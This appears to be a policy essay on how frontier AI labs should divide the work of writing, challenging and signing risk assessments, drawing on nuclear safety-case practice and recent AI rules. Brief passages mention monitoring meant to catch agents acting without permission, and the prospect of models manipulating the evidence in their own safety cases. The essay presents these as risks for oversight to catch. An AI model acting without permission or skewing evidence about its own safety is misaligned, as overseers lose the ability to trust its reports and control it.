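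ONR uses "ownership" to mean a responsibility to understand the safety case, which is different from the attachment that psychologists measured with storage boxes and Lego. In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, ONR also expects a nuclear company to know its own plant and safety case, however much work it contracts out.

For the more serious categories of work, ONR guidance provides for an independent assessment of the case by people outside the groups that produced it, and suitably senior managers must approve the documents before the activity starts. The assessors can work for the same company as the people who wrote the case. The industry also has a voluntary guide, IOWG's *Independent Oversight Good Practice Guide* (2025), on oversight by people outside the operational chain of command.

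The category of the work depends on how much harm it could do, not on how likely the authors think that harm is, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by writing down a low probability. Anthropic's policy is weaker on this point because it requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one or Anthropic itself concludes that a model crosses a threshold.

Labs cannot copy the nuclear system unchanged. ONR expects a nuclear company to reassess its safety case at least every ten years, while a frontier lab may replace its best model within months. Nuclear engineers also know far more about how a reactor can fail than anyone knows about how a new model can fail. The nuclear division of work seems easier to transfer than the paperwork. The company writes the safety case, people who did not write it check it, and a manager who understands it signs it before the activity begins.

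### What current rules require of the labs

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes its own framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. But the company only partly controls which scenarios it covers, because every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Independent outside evaluators must also assess each model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

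California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the labs. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it, but the law does not require them to use any. They must also send the state a summary of each assessment they make of the risk from using models internally.

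The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, adds outside checks but no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

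Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will therefore choose its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old arrangement, and may do so before settling the standards the auditor will presumably apply. The auditor will examine the company's controls, so the accord gives no outsider a say in which scenarios a lab considers.

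Anthropic has more detailed rules for its reviewers. A review that the trust requests can be private. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or housemate relationships with anyone there. Friendships, which METR has disclosed, are not on the list. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

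The timing of the review is less favorable, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision by the time reviewers comment. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It says it will try to work toward completing the review before the board and trust see the report, but this would help only if the executives also waited for the review before deciding.

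Anthropic's staff provide another check. The company gives the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and a version with few redactions to everyone with regular clearance. Some of these people know the models better than any outsider and can notice if the executives have softened a specialist's draft. They can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. But they can only object, and many presumably own shares in the company.

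About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether the results were right. Haddon-Cave criticized audits of this kind for examining the process behind a safety case and not its substance.

### How each view would allocate the work

An assessment involves at least seven separate jobs, and the best person for one may be the worst for another. All these rules, however, treat an assessment as one document with one author and perhaps a reviewer.

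| Stage | Involve decision-makers | Keep the writing independent | Rely on authority and incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing scenarios | Executives and specialists together | Outsiders | A regulator sets a minimum list |
| Setting thresholds | Executives, with specialists' advice | Outsiders | A law, or a rule that executives cannot change alone |
| Gathering evidence | Staff, with executives asking questions | Outsiders with full access | Staff, with penalties for hiding results |
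| Writing the argument | Executives and specialists together | Outsiders | The lab, which answers for any errors |
| Writing the rebuttal | Staff, in front of the executives | Outsiders | Anyone rewarded for finding faults |
| Signing | The chief executive | The chief executive, beside a published outside opinion | Someone who faces penalties, subject to a regulator's veto |
| Recording the decision | The executives who made it | An outside auditor | A body that can demand the record |

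The evidence does not favor any of the three columns throughout.

### Listing scenarios and setting thresholds

Outsiders are best placed to start the list of scenarios, because people inside an organization can miss a hazard even when nobody is hiding it. Leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center dismissed private spaceflight, and Shell's planning team took years to include climate change in its scenarios. But executives know what the lab plans to build next, which outsiders may not. Staff who run the models every day know which safeguards they trust least, and leaving these staff out would repeat the UK Ministry of Defence's mistake with the Nimrod's crews.

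A lab could let everyone involved add scenarios but not let its executives remove any. An executive who thought a scenario was absurd would have to write down why before setting it aside, and the scenario would stay in the report for readers to judge.

The drawback is that the list of scenarios gets long. The Nimrod Review criticized poor safety cases for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Somebody therefore has to rank the scenarios, and ONR's approach of sorting by possible harm is safer here than sorting by estimated likelihood, because likelihood is the estimate that people with a stake in the launch can most easily skew.

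Decision-makers have a stronger claim to help set thresholds, since they will have to obey them. But they may negotiate looser ones, and experiments by Latham and colleagues suggest that the level of a threshold matters more than who helped to set it. Outsiders could propose the thresholds and publish their reasons, and executives would have to do the same if they chose weaker ones.

Specialists should settle at the same time how the lab will measure whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's indicator, for example, was 1.97 against a threshold of 2. If nobody has fixed the baseline in advance, whoever writes the report can choose one after seeing how close the result is to the threshold. People who emphasize authority would add that a lab should not be able to loosen the threshold or the method of measurement without the consent of somebody outside management.

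### Evidence, argument and rebuttal

The lab's staff have to gather most of the evidence, because some tests, such as OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, need the lab's own training system. But outsiders can choose a sample of tests and repeat them without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They can do more of this if labs give them access like the METR team's at Anthropic. Executives have the least reason to be involved at this stage. They should supply facts that only they have, such as release plans and budgets, but should not otherwise influence the results.

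It is harder to decide who should write the argument. ONR keeps it inside the company because the company needs the safety case to run the plant, and the same is true of a lab. If an engineer wants to switch off a monitor for a day, the safety case should show which claims depend on that monitor. A lab is less likely to use the safety case this way if an outside firm delivers it and takes responsibility for it.

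Inside the lab, specialists rather than executives should write the argument. ONR's guide repeats a list of traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York, including the "apologetic safety case", which avoids uncomfortable truths to spare developers an expensive redesign. Executives are the most tempted to write one because they would have to pay for the redesign or explain the delay. Specialists feel this pressure too, so the lab should not tie their pay or promotion to launches.

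Executives can contribute by writing down, for each important claim in the argument, what the lab will do if the claim turns out to be false. For example, if the claim is that monitoring would catch an agent acting without permission, they would decide whether to shut down all such agents after a failure, for how long, and who could give the order. This draws on their knowledge of the business, makes them follow the argument closely, and commits them to a response in advance. It gives them no control over the specialists' estimate of how likely the failure is.

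Labs increasingly have to consider AI models as authors too. Anthropic had its model Claude review the August 2026 risk report. ONR expects companies to disclose where AI drafted text or helped with the analysis in a nuclear safety case, and the company must make sure the material is fit for its purpose. Anthropic warns that once models can largely automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. If a model has interests at all, it has a more direct conflict of interest than any executive when it helps write the case for its own safety. Labs should at least say which parts a model wrote.

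The case for using outsiders is strongest for the rebuttal, a separate document arguing that the system is unsafe. Kelly observed that building and challenging a safety case take different skills, and that the skills to challenge it are too often missing. Staff can help, especially those who already disagree with the safety case, because Nemeth and colleagues found sincere dissent more stimulating than assigned dissent. But their careers depend on the lab, so an outsider should control the text.

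Executives need to have the rebuttal before they decide. ONR lists it as a symptom of a poor safety case when a company decides what to do and only afterwards adds its argument that it has reduced the risks. A rebuttal that arrives 30 days after executives have approved a report will have the same defect, however good it is. Labs will object that waiting a month would set them back when rivals release models every few weeks. Outsiders could shorten the wait by starting from early drafts, although they would then see less of the final evidence.

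### Signing

Under all three views, someone with real authority should sign, but the views differ on who should have that authority. At the Ministry of Defence, the people who signed had the authority but did not read the documents carefully. A signature therefore provides little assurance unless the signer understands the case. One way to check is to have whoever wrote the rebuttal question the chief executive in a meeting, without specialists there to answer. The chief executive would have to explain the most dangerous scenario, the weakest claim in the argument and the planned response.

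Supporters of the authority view would say this is just for show unless somebody can refuse to sign. Anthropic gives its board and trust that power only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models. Extending it to every report would be a simple change. The accord's board committees could have the same power at other companies, but their stated job is to oversee controls and make sure problems are fixed, not to approve releases.

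### A worked example

The expression N × A shows why this mixed arrangement might work better than either extreme. N again stands for noticing a real hazard and A for acting on it. All the numbers here are invented.

| Who writes | N | A | N × A | N × A if a binding rule makes A 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, including decision-makers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Outsiders | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
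| Outsiders list scenarios, decision-makers work out responses | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Without a binding rule, the mixed arrangement is clearly best. Its N is only a little lower than the outsiders', and its A only a little lower than the insiders'. The result does not depend on a large benefit from involving executives, because with N at 0.65, the mixed arrangement needs an A of only about 0.37 to match the 0.24 for insiders writing alone.

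If a rule forces the lab to act on 80 percent of the hazards an assessment identifies, no matter who wrote it, authorship affects only how many hazards it identifies. Outside authors identify more, so involving executives would only reduce the number of hazards the lab acts on.

Real rules cover some hazards and not others. Suppose that the rule applies to a share *p* of the hazards and that A keeps its old value for the rest:

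**Outsiders: 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5*p*)**

**Mixed arrangement: 0.65 × (0.55 + 0.25*p*)**

Outsiders do better than insiders once the rule covers about 11 percent of hazards, but they do better than the mixed arrangement only once it covers about 79 percent. Coverage for American labs is probably far below 79 percent, because the accord is voluntary and SB 53 mostly holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. On these numbers, a lab should choose the mixed arrangement now, and legislators who pass a strict rule should give outsiders more of the writing at the same time.

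A binding rule could also lower N. The German banks' risk estimates fell when their capital requirements came to depend on those estimates, and a lab's staff would likewise have more reason to avoid a finding that automatically stopped a launch. If the rule lowered the insiders' N from 0.4 to 0.3, their result would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, the same as before the rule, even though the lab was obeying it.

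The sum leaves out false alarms, and counting them could reverse the ranking. Suppose that a lab faces 100 possible hazards, of which 10 are real. Insiders flag 4 of the real ones and 9 of the others, while outsiders flag 7 and 30. If the lab acts on 80 percent of everything flagged, it responds to 3.2 real hazards and 7.2 false ones when insiders write the list, and to 5.6 real and 24 false ones when outsiders do. The outsiders' list adds 2.4 useful responses and 16.8 needless ones, or seven needless ones for each useful one. That ratio is easy to defend if the response is an extra week of tests and the hazard is a pandemic, but harder to defend if each response cancels a release.

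False alarms may also lower A over time, as executives learn to expect them. The sum also counts every hazard equally, so an arrangement that catches nine minor hazards but misses the worst one scores very well.

### A decision log

Nobody knows the real values of N and A at any lab. A lab could start to measure A by logging each major decision about training, release or safeguards. Each entry needs to include what the decision-makers intended to do before they saw the assessment, what they decided afterwards, and the reason for any difference. The example in this table is invented.

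| Entry | When the lab writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended decision | Before the assessment arrives | Release the model on March 10 with the current safeguards |
| What would change it | Before the assessment arrives | A chance of serious safeguard failure of 5 percent or more |
| What the assessment found | On arrival | Specialists' argument: 2 percent. Outside rebuttal: 8 percent |
| Who wrote each part | On arrival | Outsiders listed the scenarios and wrote the rebuttal, and staff wrote the argument |
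| Decision made | On the day | Release on March 31 with additional monitoring |
| Reason | On the day | The rebuttal showed that the monitoring missed one kind of task |
| Other events since the first entry | On the day | A rival released a similar model on March 4 |

Anthropic already does part of this. It must explain in its risk reports how it decided to use certain models internally and how its safeguards have changed since the previous report. But its policy does not require it to state what the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had planned to do before they read the report, so readers can see what they decided but not whether the report changed their decisions.

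Entries like these would have helped show whether the warning about Astra or the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause training in 2026, and whether OpenAI set its standard for GPT-6.1 Astra before seeing the results.

Executives could game the log, most easily by recording a reckless plan, such as a release with no new safeguards, and then taking credit for retreating to what they had wanted all along. The log's keeper should therefore copy the intended decision from documents the company needs for other purposes, such as launch calendars, bookings of computing power and promises to customers. That person should report to the board committee instead of to the product side. The auditors that labs are hiring under the accord could check the dates.

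Most of the log would have to stay confidential, since it would reveal release plans. A lab could still publish how many assessments it received each year, with separate counts for those that led it to change its tests, its safeguards, a release or training run, or only the wording. Many assessments should change nothing, because many plans are sound. The entries to examine are those where the assessment crossed the level executives had named in advance and they went ahead as planned. They may have had a good reason, and the log would contain the reason they gave at the time.
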